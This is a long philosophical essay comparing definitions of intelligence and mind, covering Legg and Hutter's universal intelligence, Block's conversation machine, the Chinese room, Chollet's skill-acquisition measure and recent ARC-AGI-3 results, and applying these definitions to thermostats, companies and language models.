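Habits tend to fail when conditions change, for example when the coins are biased or the hotel has longer pipes. Success at one task in one setting is therefore poor evidence of understanding, but continued success after unfamiliar changes is much better evidence.

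### Understanding without acting

A pure spectator is the opposite case. Imagine a being that has watched the Earth's weather for centuries and understands it thoroughly, but never does anything. Its universal intelligence is the same as a stone's, because they have the same policy. (Both would still earn the full reward in the palace.)

Legg and Hutter leave such a being out because they think its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. They criticise a rival test made up of separate problems, writing that success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator". They respond similarly to Searle's Chinese room. If understanding improves performance, their measure already partly captures it, and if it has no measurable effects, they don't know how to define it.

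This is a good answer for a spectator who would speak if asked. Some computable environments consist of questions and reward correct answers, and a spectator who always gave an honest forecast would score well in them. The spectator would do badly only in environments that reward false forecasts.

Even if a spectator never responds, its internal activity could be evidence that it understands. In the experiments on planetary orbits, researchers looked for knowledge of gravity in a network's internal activity. Richens and colleagues concede that their method may miss what an agent knows if the agent plans badly, and that examining its internal activity may reveal more. The spectator's understanding would also have a practical consequence if we could read its model of the weather and use it to forecast storms. Richens and colleagues mention proposals to build AI systems as passive oracles, which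 make predictions but do not act, because their designers consider agents unsafe.

We would still have to distinguish the spectator's understanding from the contents of a textbook. We could, for example, alter the spectator's representation of the ocean's temperature and see whether it then expected different storms. A measure based only on actions can't detect such intelligence, but Legg and Hutter's claim that it is unobservable is too strong, because we could observe it with a test like this.

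Ma and Narayanan would exclude the spectator for other reasons. They define intelligence as the combination of motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience, and they argue that learning about causes requires interaction. A spectator that wants nothing lacks motivation. But the claim about causes goes too far, since astronomers learned how gravity works by observing comets and moons under naturally varying conditions. A spectator can learn only from the variation that happens to occur. As Richens and Everitt point out, statistics about two variables generally don't show which one causes the other, so a spectator may be unable to discover some causes.

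The proposed definition of a mind requires seeking as well as understanding. A spectator that never acts on the world can still seek understanding if it keeps looking for shorter descriptions of its records, which is the drive Schmidhuber described. It would not be seeking understanding if it were built with a finished model and never tried to improve it.

### When the two families agree

Goal-based and understanding-based definitions agree most closely about agents that must achieve many goals over many steps, or keep succeeding when conditions change. The goals must be varied enough that, for any two ways the world might work, at least one goal requires different actions. A taxi driver who may have to go anywhere in a city needs to know its streets, while a bus driver needs to know only one route. Neither needs to know where the drains run, so even the taxi driver's success is evidence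 only that she understands the parts of the city that affect her work.

The agent must also have goals and act on what it understands, or it will be like the spectator. And its success must come from a model it uses. The theorems about recovering information from its choices don't guarantee this.

The theorems don't show that an agent must *seek* understanding, because they describe agents that are already competent. A driver born with a perfect map of the city could meet all of the theorems' conditions without being curious about anything. Universal intelligence comes closer to requiring a search for understanding, since an agent often has to experiment to find out what earns reward. But it favours experiments only when they are expected to gain more reward than they lose, which they weren't in the example of the 101 levers. The two families agree about seeking understanding only when finding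 out more is also the best way to achieve the goal.

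## Do the resources used and the inner workings matter?

Universal intelligence depends only on an agent's policy. Two agents that would act alike in every situation get the same score, even if one works out its actions and the other looks them up in a list. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine meant to show that any definition of this kind is wrong.

### Block's conversation machine

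Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* begins with the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. One of Block's complaints is that people are too easy to fool. A program of about 200 lines once imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and turning them into questions, and its inventor's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

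Block therefore drops the judge and gives the behavioural view a better definition, in which intelligence in conversation is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He uses the word "capacity" so that the definition includes paralysed people, who could reply if their muscles worked, and people who only pretend to be stupid.

The machine meets even this definition. Two people could type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Block imagines a huge team of programmers who find every conversation in which the second speaker's replies are sensible, and record them all on tape. To keep the replies consistent, the team might give the answers that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When someone types a remark, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second line. After the next remark, it finds the conversations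 that begin with those three lines and types the fourth line of one of them.

The machine will even seem to remember things. If a woman types that her name is Ruth and asks for her name half an hour later, the machine will answer "Ruth", because the team threw out the conversations with a wrong answer. Yet Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that any wit it shows belongs to the programmers. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but we can't judge his own chess ability from them.

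Block thinks the machine is stupid because all it does is search a list. He doesn't think copying its programmers is the essential fault, since the machine would be just as stupid if the same tape had come into existence by a cosmic accident. He admits that he can't say what richer kind of processing is needed for intelligence, but he denies that it must resemble ours. If we met Martians who talked and behaved like people, and then found that their psychology worked quite differently, he would still call them intelligent.

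Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason, not a quality that one chess player can have more of than another. His machine is therefore an objection to behavioural definitions of a mind at least as much as to measures of intelligence.

### AIXI's actions in a table

Leike and Hutter proved that a lookup table can also score extremely well on universal intelligence. They use a version of the measure that gives less weight to later rewards. If two policies choose the same actions for the first k steps, their scores can differ by no more than the share of the total weight that falls on rewards after step k. Suppose each step counts for 5% less than the one before. The share left after k steps is then 0.95^k, which drops below 0.01 at k = 90. A policy that looks up AIXI's first 90 actions in a table and then repeats one action forever therefore scores within 0.01 of the maximum.

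This table contains an action for every history of observations and rewards that AIXI could meet in those 90 steps. Unlike Deep Blue, it isn't limited to one game, and it does as well as AIXI would in coin games, mazes and everything else. It also seems to learn within each environment, for the same reason that Block's machine seems to remember Ruth.

AIXI is incomputable, but a program can store any finite table, so some ordinary program has this policy. The proof doesn't provide a way to write that program. No general method can fill in such tables for every k, because it would compute AIXI.

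An understanding-based definition excludes both lookup tables, because a list of responses compresses nothing and a system that only looks things up isn't trying to find anything out.

### The size of the table

An obvious reply to Block is that nobody could ever build his machine. Block uses an estimate of 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10^15 of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, so the number of possible conversations is

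(10^15)^100 = 10^1500.

The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Block mentions a smaller version that stores the conversations as a tree, with one reply to each possible remark. Only the other person's 50 remarks create branches, but that still makes (10^15)^50, or 10^750, replies to the last remark alone. If each reply took up one atom, the universe would not have enough atoms for the replies to the sixth remark.

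The table of AIXI's actions is smaller but still too large to build. Even if the environment could send only two different signals, the number of histories would double at every step, and a table covering 90 steps would need about 10^27 entries.

Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, even if no one could build it. The claim that intelligence *is* the capacity to reply sensibly is about what the concept means, so one imaginable case of that capacity without intelligence is enough to refute it. He adds that the machine might fit on a tape in a universe where matter was infinitely divisible, and that the laws of human psychology could be the same there as here.

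This answer works against a definition that reports how people use the word. It is much weaker against an explication, which departs very little from ordinary usage if it gets only an impossible machine wrong. Block considers this defence and replies that nobody had given any reason to expect the behavioural definition to be fruitful. That was a fair complaint in 1981, but it is harder to make about universal intelligence, which has led to much theory.

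Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that the definition could require efficiency. Intelligence would then be the capacity to reply sensibly by a method that avoids an exponential explosion, in which every extra remark multiplies the resources needed. Block objects that this concedes his main point, since it makes intelligence depend partly on what goes on inside. He also argues that the requirement would be either too weak or too strong. If the method only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, a smaller table with some clever tricks might qualify by managing an hour's chat. If the method has to avoid the explosion altogether, humans might not qualify, because our brains may also use methods that would become unmanageable on long enough tasks.

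The first objection is right, although a limit on resources still allows almost any kind of processing within it. The dilemma is less troubling, because a brain has around 10^11 neurons and the tree needs 10^750 replies. Almost any limit between those numbers would exclude the tree but not the brain.

Block also describes a computer that imitates a man by calculating the path of every particle in his body. Each extra minute of conversation takes about the same amount of extra work, so a ban on combinatorial explosions wouldn't exclude it. He thinks this computer is unintelligent too, but admits that his argument is incomplete. This case is much less clear than the tape, because everything that happens in the man's brain has a counterpart somewhere in the calculation.

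### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argues that no program could produce understanding simply by running. He imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English that tell him which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to the symbols that come in. The rules identify the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the incoming symbols are stories and questions about them, and his responses are answers as good as a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand any Chinese, and he concludes that a computer running the same program doesn't either, because it has nothing that he lacks.

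The programs Searle had in mind did more than look up answers in a table. One of them, from Roger Schank's group at Yale, could answer questions about things a story left unsaid. If a man orders a hamburger, gets one burnt to a crisp and storms out without paying, the program uses stored information about what usually happens in restaurants to infer that he didn't eat it. This stored information somewhat resembles what Thórisson and colleagues call a model, so if Searle is right, having a usable model isn't enough for understanding.

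The most common objection, the systems reply, is that the man in the room is only one part of a system that includes the rules, the notes and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answers that he could memorise everything and do the work in his head, outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know that the stories were about hamburgers.

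John McCarthy liked this version of the example and thought it supported the opposing view. His *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1990) compares the man to a computer running an interpreter, a program that carries out the instructions of another program. Computers run interpreters all the time, and nobody expects the interpreter to have all the abilities of the program it runs.

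The philosopher David Cole developed a similar idea, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* calls the virtual mind reply. If people outside ask in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers won't describe Searle. A program could also answer in Korean as a second character with different memories, and each character could deny knowing the other's language. On this view, any understanding belongs to the characters the program creates rather than to the man or the room, so Searle's ignorance of Chinese is as irrelevant as a single neuron's ignorance of English.

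These replies show that Searle can't infer "nothing here understands" from "the man doesn't understand" without a further argument. They don't show that anything in the room understands. Searle complains that the systems reply is only an assertion that the whole system understands, and he has a point if the only evidence is the quality of the answers. Block's tape could give equally good answers, and hardly anyone would say the tape understands them.

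Another reply is that the room lacks contact with the world. People know what a hamburger is because they have seen and eaten one, so perhaps a robot with cameras and arms could learn the meaning of the word as a child does. In response, Searle imagines himself in a room inside the robot, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*. Some of his symbols now come from a camera and others move the legs, but he still only follows rules about shapes. He adds that the robot reply gives up the view he was attacking, because it makes understanding depend on causal links to the world as well as on the program. Someone defining a mind can accept that requirement, since an agent that observes and acts on its environment already has such links.

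We have more than behaviour to go on when we judge other people, contrary to the reply that we should judge the room by its behaviour because that is how we judge people. Block points out that experiments in psychology give overwhelming evidence against the idea that people retrieve their remarks from a stored list. Evidence about inner workings is hard to get, but researchers collected some when they read forces from the activity of an orbit-predicting network.

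The remaining disagreement is largely about the word "understanding". Searle later restated his conclusion in terms of consciousness and of symbols being about something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the original argument doesn't directly support this restatement, and someone could hold that a program creates understanding without creating consciousness. If understanding means having models that a system uses to predict, explain and plan, whether the room understands depends on what is in the rule book. If it means consciously grasping what the symbols mean, knowing what is in the rule book won't settle the question. Under either definition, giving the right answers isn't enough to show that a system understands.

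### Adapting with too little knowledge and time

In his 2019 paper on defining AI, Pei Wang describes intelligence as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. He means that the system has a fixed amount of memory and processing power, that new problems can arrive at any moment and need a prompt response, and that these problems can be about anything, including things the system has never encountered.

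A doctor in an emergency department works under all three constraints. She can't read every relevant paper before treating a patient, more patients may come in while she is thinking, and one of them may have symptoms nobody has described before. She has to use what she has learned from past cases and decide which patient needs her attention first. For Wang, intelligence is managing this as well as one's knowledge and time allow.

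Block's machine doesn't meet Wang's definition of intelligence because it never lacks an answer. AIXI, the agent at the top of Legg and Hutter's scale, doesn't meet it either, because it needs unlimited computing power.

His definition also separates intelligence from performance. A pocket calculator does perfect arithmetic without adapting to anything, while a young system that adapts well may be bad at almost everything because it has had little experience. This fits the common view that a bright child is intelligent before she knows much. But it also makes systems hard to rank, because the definition doesn't provide a number and we can't simply count the problems a system solves.

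### Efficiency in acquiring skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet proposes a numerical measure of intelligence, which he defines as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. He argues that skill by itself is poor evidence of intelligence because designers can make a system good at nearly any particular task by giving it enough training data or built-in knowledge, without making it better at learning new tasks.

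His formula gives a system a score for each task on which it reaches a chosen level of skill. Leaving out some weights, the score is

generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience).

Prior knowledge is how much of the solution the system had at the start, and experience is how much relevant new information it received while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how much of the solution comes from neither the training examples nor the system's starting state. Chollet measures all three as fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task, so they depend on a reference machine, as Legg and Hutter's weights do. He then averages the scores over all the tasks in the range, and can give more weight to tasks people value more.

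Suppose that Anna and Ben learn a new card game to the same standard. Its difficulty is 0.6 for both, and both start with prior knowledge worth 0.2 from other card games. Anna remembers what she sees and needs experience worth 1.0, so her score is 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 1.0), or 0.5. Ben often forgets what he sees and has to see it again, so he needs experience worth 2.2, and his score is 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 2.2), or 0.25. By this measure, Anna is twice as intelligent as Ben on this task, even though they now play equally well.

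Under Chollet's formula, a program whose author had written the whole solution into it would score zero, however well it played, because it would have nothing left to generalise to and the difficulty would therefore be zero. Block's machine would score zero for the same reason. The formula thus excludes lookup tables without limiting their size, because the score depends on where the answers came from.

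The formula requires information about a system's past, so two players who are now identical in every way could differ in intelligence because one learned the game in an afternoon and the other in a year. That is odd for a measure of what a system is like now. Chollet could reply that the past is only evidence of how the system learns, but identical players would learn the next game equally fast, so the evidence would be misleading about at least one of them.

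### A thermodynamic definition

Chollet counts information but not computing time or energy. Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, adds energy. A crystal or a hurricane also uses energy to build up or maintain order, so any physical definition has to say what makes some order intelligent. Djordjevic says the order has to be useful, and defines intelligence as a system's capacity, within limited resources, to acquire, compress and use internal structure that improves its prediction, control and robustness in a range of environments.

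This definition has three quantities. Useful structure is the number of bits a system's internal state carries about what matters to its survival or goals, beyond what its recent observations provide. Acquisition efficiency is the gain in useful structure divided by the energy the system dissipates while learning. Adaptive reach is the system's average chance of success over a chosen set of environments.

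Djordjevic gives the example of three agents that each see two random bits. The first bit determines which action is right, and the second is irrelevant. One agent learns to store only the first bit, another stores both bits in a lookup table, and the third stores only the irrelevant bit.

| Agent | Bits stored | Useful bits | Energy used in learning | Useful bits per unit of energy | Success in training | Adaptive reach |
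|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule learner | 1 | 1 | 16 | 0.0625 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Lookup table | 2 | 1 | 24 | 0.0417 | 100% | 0.54 |
| Noise memoriser | 1 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 50% | 0 |

The unit of energy is the least that physics allows for erasing one bit. The rule learner and the table look the same in training, but the table does much worse when the environments contain more meaningless bits. The energy comparison is weaker evidence because it follows from the assumption that the table erases three bits per round and the others erase two. It shows how to do the calculation but doesn't show that tables waste energy.

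Separating the three quantities is the most useful part of the proposal. A fully trained system that has stopped learning has an acquisition efficiency of zero, but it keeps its useful structure and its reach, so Djordjevic doesn't have to call it stupid. The retired heating engineer, who understands boilers and has stopped learning about them, would get credit for what she knows. The goals and environments still have to be chosen, and Djordjevic says physics alone can't determine them.

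### The case against efficiency

Legg and Hutter accept in their 2007 paper that the example of Block's machine applies to their measure. They reply that an agent with a very high score can succeed in a huge range of environments, which is the ability they set out to measure. They don't care whether the agent relies on a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table.

Their formula follows this view strictly, because the environment waits as long as the agent needs. An agent that thinks for a thousand years before each chess move gets the same score as one that plays the same moves in a second.

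There are good reasons to judge ability separately from resource use. If a machine the size of a city discovered a cure for every cancer, it would be strange to call it unintelligent because it used a lot of electricity. Dividing success by resources can also favour trivial systems. A thermostat uses so little energy that its success per joule might exceed a physicist's. Resources also include time, memory, energy, data and money, and nobody has agreed on how to weigh these against each other to get a single figure for efficiency.

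However, everyday judgements of intelligence do take account of effort. If two pupils solve the same problem, and one sees the answer at once while the other tries all 5,000 possibilities, their teacher will think the first is more intelligent. Legg and Hutter can reply that the first pupil will also solve harder problems in the time available, so her ability is greater. That is usually true of real agents. No physical agent can get a high score by brute force in very many environments, so one with a high score must be fairly efficient, whether or not the definition mentions efficiency.

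The two sides therefore disagree mainly about agents that couldn't exist, such as Block's machine and AIXI, and about real systems that are somewhat wasteful. For the real systems, it seems better to report ability and resource use separately, as Djordjevic does, than to combine them in one number and lose information about both.

### How Chollet's approach has fared

Chollet published a test along with his definition, and its problems are now part of ARC-AGI-1. Each problem shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Every problem has a different rule, so memorising old solutions doesn't help. The problems assume only basic knowledge, such as what an object is and simple geometry. A second version, with more complex rules, followed in March 2025.

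The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and achieve it. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, says that its staff tried the games on about 500 members of the public and that people can solve all of them. The score takes account of how many actions a player needs, because each action gives the player experience of the game. Experience is the part of Chollet's definition that the earlier versions captured least well.

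In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with another. The standard setup carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work. The 99.9% came from a run with a lower reasoning effort setting. When both setups used the maximum setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%.

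OpenAI and the ARC Prize Foundation had already argued about this over an earlier model. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official setup, which discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The foundation defended a single standard setup as the fair way to compare models. It now publishes both results because it regards them as answers to different questions.

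The gap between the scores raises the same issue as the systems reply to Searle. A person who forgot her reasoning after every move, and had only her own notes to go by, would also do worse at an unfamiliar game. We would probably blame the forgetting and not her intelligence. If the agent is the model together with its memory, 99.9% is the fairer score. The standard score instead measures how well a model can decide what to write down.

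Astra also learned from less experience than people did. In the run that scored 98.6%, it used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who completed the level, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient in this way even after AI could solve the games.

The system was less efficient than people in its use of other resources. That run cost $17,332. The foundation paid its human players about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, and estimates that electricity equal to the energy a player's brain uses would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game. A system can therefore be more efficient than a person in its use of experience and far less efficient in its use of energy, so we can't tell which of them is more intelligent from a definition that mentions only efficiency.

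A count of actions also leaves out prior knowledge, which is half of the denominator in Chollet's formula. Astra had trained on an enormous amount of data before it played the games, and the formula would count any relevant part of that training as prior knowledge. People bring a lifetime of experience too. The test sensibly deals with this by using games that need very little prior knowledge, but it can't guarantee that human and AI players started with the same amount.

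Some of the evidence concerns Astra's methods as well as its performance. It kept notes on where objects were, how they interacted and which actions to take in what order, using a compact notation it invented as it played. In a separate setup that let it write programs, it built a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat and moving guards, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. This is much closer to building and testing a model, which an understanding-based definition requires, than to using a lookup table.

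Other models soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores from November 2026 of 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The list also shows GPT-6 at 99.95%, so these scores probably come from setups that keep a model's reasoning. The best score on the list in July was 30.16%.

When the foundation launched the test, it said a perfect score would not prove that a system had artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It calls Astra's result meaningful progress but doesn't claim that Astra meets this definition. The games have fixed rules and clear endings, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Many human skills, such as running a business or raising a child, have none of these features.

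## Which systems does each definition count as minds?

A definition that deals well with impossible machines can still give strange results for ordinary things. To check, we can apply several definitions to a thermostat, a bacterium, natural selection, a company, a chess program, a scientific community, and a present-day language model. We consider the language model both when it answers a single question and when it works as an agent that uses tools and keeps notes over many steps.

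This section compares the proposed definition of a mind with Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, Yudkowsky's efficient cross-domain optimisation (which builds on optimisation power) and Chollet's efficient acquisition of skills. These three measure intelligence and set no minimum for being a mind. Chen mentions Carnap's distinction between concepts that classify things, compare them or put a number on them. The proposed definition classifies systems, while universal intelligence gives them a number. Anyone using universal intelligence to identify minds would therefore have to choose a minimum score.

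Each entry in the table gives a verdict and the word in the definition that determines it. Nobody has calculated most of these scores, so the verdicts are estimates.

| System | Seeks to understand other complex systems | Universal intelligence | Efficient cross-domain optimisation | Efficient skill acquisition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No: *seeks* | Close to a random agent's: *wide range* | No: *cross-domain* | No: *acquisition* |
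| Bacterium | No, or barely: *understand* | Very low: *wide range* | Barely: *cross-domain* | No: *acquisition* |
| Natural selection | No: *seeks* | Low: *agent* | Yes, but weakly: *efficient* | Yes, but weakly: *efficient* |
| Company | Yes, if groups count: *system* | High: *wide range* | Yes, with a deduction for wealth: *efficient* | Yes: *acquisition* |
| Chess program | No: *understand* | Very low: *wide range* | No: *cross-domain* | No: *acquisition* |
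| Scientific community | Yes, if groups count: *system* | High: *wide range* | Yes: *cross-domain* | Yes: *acquisition* |
| Language model, one question | Probably: *seeks* | Low: *wide range* | Yes: *cross-domain* | No: *acquisition* |
| Same model as an agent | Yes: *seeks* | High: *wide range* | Yes: *cross-domain* | Yes: *acquisition* |

### Where the verdicts conflict

The thermostat does badly on every definition, although it steers its surroundings. Suppose a room could be at any temperature from 0 to 32 degrees, and the thermostat keeps it within half a degree of 20. Only 1/32 of the possible temperatures are that close to 20, so the result counts as 5 bits. But the thermostat can steer only temperature, and it never changes how it works.

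A swimming bacterium such as *E. coli* compares the amount of sugar around it with the amount a few seconds earlier, and swims in the same direction for longer when the amount is rising. This is a simple investigation, so the bacterium seeks if investigating as a means to something else counts as seeking. However, it only finds out whether the sugar is increasing, and it has no model of where the sugar comes from. We could call a memory with two or three settings a very small model, but then a thermostat has one too.

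Natural selection is harder to classify. Yudkowsky's *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* treats it and human intelligence as special cases of optimisation, because both hit tiny targets in an enormous space of possible designs. Until humans appeared, natural selection could solve a far wider range of design problems than any animal's brain. It produced butterflies, cats and dinosaurs, and it built on its earlier results, whereas most of what a cat learns is lost when the cat dies. Natural selection therefore ranks above the cat by the "cross-domain" criterion that excludes the chess program.

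Only the word "efficient" can reverse that ranking, and it also places natural selection below a human engineer. But inefficiency only lowers a score, so by this definition natural selection still has some intelligence, though it is very wasteful.

Yudkowsky objects when people group intelligence and natural selection together. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he calls them "almost absolutely different" in several important ways, one being that an intelligence can try things out in simulation while natural selection has to try everything in reality. His definition of intelligence doesn't mention this difference, but an understanding-based definition implicitly includes it, because simulating something requires a model of it.

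Natural selection has a universal intelligence score only if we are willing to describe it as an agent, perhaps by calling new variants its actions and their survival its reward. A computer program that bred policies this way would slowly pick up regularities in many environments, so it would probably outscore a random agent.

The proposed definition excludes a chess program like Deep Blue, but for a less obvious reason than the other definitions do. Deep Blue examines millions of positions to find the best move, but it seeks only a move, and it begins the next game with no better understanding of chess than it had before. AlphaZero has a stronger claim to being a mind during its training, because training improved its own judgement of positions.

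A company with a research department may study its customers for a century while its whole staff changes several times. If groups count as systems, the company is a mind under this definition because it seeks to understand other complex systems. A market is a weaker candidate because, although prices respond to a copper shortage, only the individual traders try to find out its cause, each for herself.

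A company could score at least as high on universal intelligence as its best employee would alone, by always following her advice. The measure ignores speed, so holding a meeting before every action would not lower the company's score.

The scientific community fits the proposed definition better than anything else on the list, since its whole purpose is to understand complex systems. Yet hardly anyone would call it a mind, and most people would say that it consists of minds. The definition could exclude systems made of other minds, but that rule would be invented just to handle groups. It could instead require the model to belong to the system as a whole and not only to its members. A scientific community might still qualify, because no single person understands everything that goes into a climate forecast. If the definition is an explication, its defender can accept this counterintuitive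 result, but the defined concept is then considerably less similar to the ordinary one.

### One network, two verdicts

The two language-model rows describe the same trained network. Even a single answer from it scores very high on optimisation power. There are 26^100 strings of 100 letters, or about 2^470. If 2^100 of them were equally good answers, producing one would still count as 370 bits, compared with 5 for the thermostat. The model can also answer questions well on almost any subject, so "cross-domain" doesn't exclude it.

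Universal intelligence scores policies, so it distinguishes a model that answers once and stops from an agent that continues to act. The model can earn only the rewards that depend on its first action, while the agent can use early rewards to choose later actions.

The definitions differ even more sharply over skill acquisition. In *On the Definition of Intelligence*, Ng (2025) describes a deterministic language model with fixed parameters, which Ng says can't learn but counts as intelligent on any subject where it answers correctly. By Chollet's definition, a model that only answers has skill but gives no evidence of intelligence. An agent built on a fixed network can still learn by keeping notes, however, as GPT-6 Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

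Under the proposed definition, a model that isn't investigating anything still counts as a mind if it is disposed to investigate. A sensible limit on dispositions is to count only what a system would do as it is built, in conditions it could ordinarily meet. If tools and notes are part of how the system is built, the agent that combines them with the model is a different, larger system, and only the agent qualifies. If they are conditions, the model already qualifies when it answers a single question, much as a curious person is still curious while filling in a form. The second view is more plausible because the model chooses what to look up. A search tool gives it a way to investigate, as a telephone would give a person, without making it a different system.

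### Too much and too little

Definitions based on success tend to count too many systems as minds. Legg and Hutter note that psychologists can check an intelligence test for children by seeing whether it predicts success at school, but that it is less clear how to check a test for animals. If the standard were survival or number of offspring, they point out, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. With enough food, a bacterium that divided every 20 minutes would have 2^72 descendants after a day, or nearly 5 × 10^21.

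Their own measure avoids this result because the environment sets the goal. Reproducing raises an agent's score only where it earns a reward, so a bacterium gets hardly any credit for reproducing, which is what it does best.

Ng's definition of intelligence, the ability to generate further examples of a concept from given examples, includes even more systems. Ng accepts that a company making products in keeping with its brand is intelligent in this sense, and so is a species that reproduces. A photocopier would also qualify, because a system does well under Ng's formula when none of the chosen judges can tell its output from the originals, and the output doesn't have to be new.

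Definitions that don't mention success can also have this problem. In 1921 the psychologist V. A. C. Henmon defined intelligence as "the capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed". Legg and Hutter ask whether a library would then be intelligent. They suggest that information counts as knowledge only if something can use it for a number of purposes, which brings success back into the definition.

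Definitions based on human-like faculties exclude too many systems. Lewis Terman, who developed the English version of the first modern intelligence test, defined intelligence as the ability "to carry on abstract thinking". That probably excludes most animals, and it leaves abstract thinking undefined. A statement signed by 52 experts lists more faculties, including planning, solving problems, comprehending complex ideas and learning quickly. Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't list faculties, so it would still include an alien that achieved its goals through a faculty people lack.

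A definition that lists faculties can also change to suit the systems being judged. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell describes this happening to artificial general intelligence (AGI). When it became clear that robots would keep struggling with physical objects, common definitions of AGI stopped requiring physical abilities. They narrowed to mastery of cognitive tasks, and then to whatever a person could do at a computer.

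People often repair a definition by adding a clause that excludes one awkward case. "Cross-domain" excludes the chess program, "efficient" discounts success that comes only from having a lot of money, and Flint's requirement of a small target excludes bottle caps. With enough of these clauses, the definition becomes a list of judgments its author had already made.

Some repairs to a definition also make it fail on cases it had handled correctly. *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, a forum post that summarises Yudkowsky's essay, suggests dividing optimisation power by the amount of prior optimisation that went into the system, instead of by resources. This correctly gives Deep Blue a low score, because its engineers had done so much of the work. But the human brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of natural selection. If that counts as prior optimisation, people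 get a tiny score too. Excluding it would require a reason to count the engineers' work but not natural selection.

A new clause in a definition is worth having if it also gives sensible results in cases its author didn't have in mind. Chollet's allowance for prior knowledge excludes lookup tables and most chess programs, and it also explains why a high exam mark means less when the student has seen the questions beforehand. The word "other" in the proposed definition is much less useful, because it excludes only a being that studies nothing but itself.

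### Wolfram's argument

In *A New Kind of Science*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram argues that very simple physical systems show the usual marks of intelligence. Learning and memory need only a structure that forms in response to input, lasts a long time and affects what the system does later. A stream that carves a channel in rock meets this description, because the channel then guides the water. Adaptation is just as common. A fluid flowing around a complicated object, for example, adapts to the object's shape in the sense that it minimises the energy it dissipates. Handling abstractions is also easy, since we can view features of any computation as abstract representations of its input.

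In the section *Intelligence in the Universe*, Wolfram argues more generally from his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which implies that a vast range of systems, including some with very simple rules, perform equally sophisticated computations. If intelligence were the ability to perform such computations, it would be widespread, and people who say that the weather has a mind of its own would be roughly right.

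Wolfram doesn't conclude that the weather is intelligent in the ordinary sense. He guesses that there is no general definition of intelligence, and that any workable definition will depend on rather specific details of human intelligence. He thinks the same is true of life. People once believed that almost anything that moved spontaneously and responded to stimuli must be alive.

His examples do show that "learns", "adapts" and "handles abstractions" are too loose to define intelligence by themselves. The examples are less of a problem for definitions that specify how much a system must do and over what range. The stream would carve the same channel no matter what was rewarded, so its universal intelligence would be about as low as the thermostat's. It also doesn't meet the definition of a mind as a system that seeks to understand other complex systems, because it isn't looking for a better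 model of anything.

The argument from computation has a different weakness. Being able to perform any computation from the right starting conditions doesn't make a system likely to perform a useful one. A computer with no software can't play chess, even though it could run any chess program. The weather might carry out sophisticated computations without using the results to predict anything or reach a goal.

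Wolfram's guess that definitions depend on the human case is more plausible. Exact definitions avoid his examples through choices, such as a reference machine, a way of counting outcomes or a range of tasks, and people tend to make these choices with human interests in mind. The computer scientist Hector Zenil, whose team devised a new test for AI, goes further. In an interview for Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), he says that all our current definitions are based on what we perceive as human intelligence. His claim is too strong for Legg and Hutter's formula, which includes no human trait, though they derived it from psychologists' definitions of human intelligence.

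### Is there a single concept?

Among people, the choice of definition often makes little practical difference. Legg and Hutter report that people who do well at one kind of mental task, such as reasoning, also tend to do well at others, such as spatial thinking. The psychologist Charles Spearman called this correlation *g*, for general intelligence. Louis Thurstone instead divided intelligence into seven primary abilities, and J. P. Guilford's theory had 120 categories. Many psychologists now accept a hierarchy, with *g* at the top and more specialised abilities below it.

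Abilities that correlate among people needn't correlate among bacteria, companies and computer programs. A person who plays chess as well as Deep Blue can also learn a new card game, but Deep Blue can't. We would expect the conflicts in the table if the word "intelligence" developed among creatures whose abilities usually go together, and people then applied it to systems whose abilities don't.

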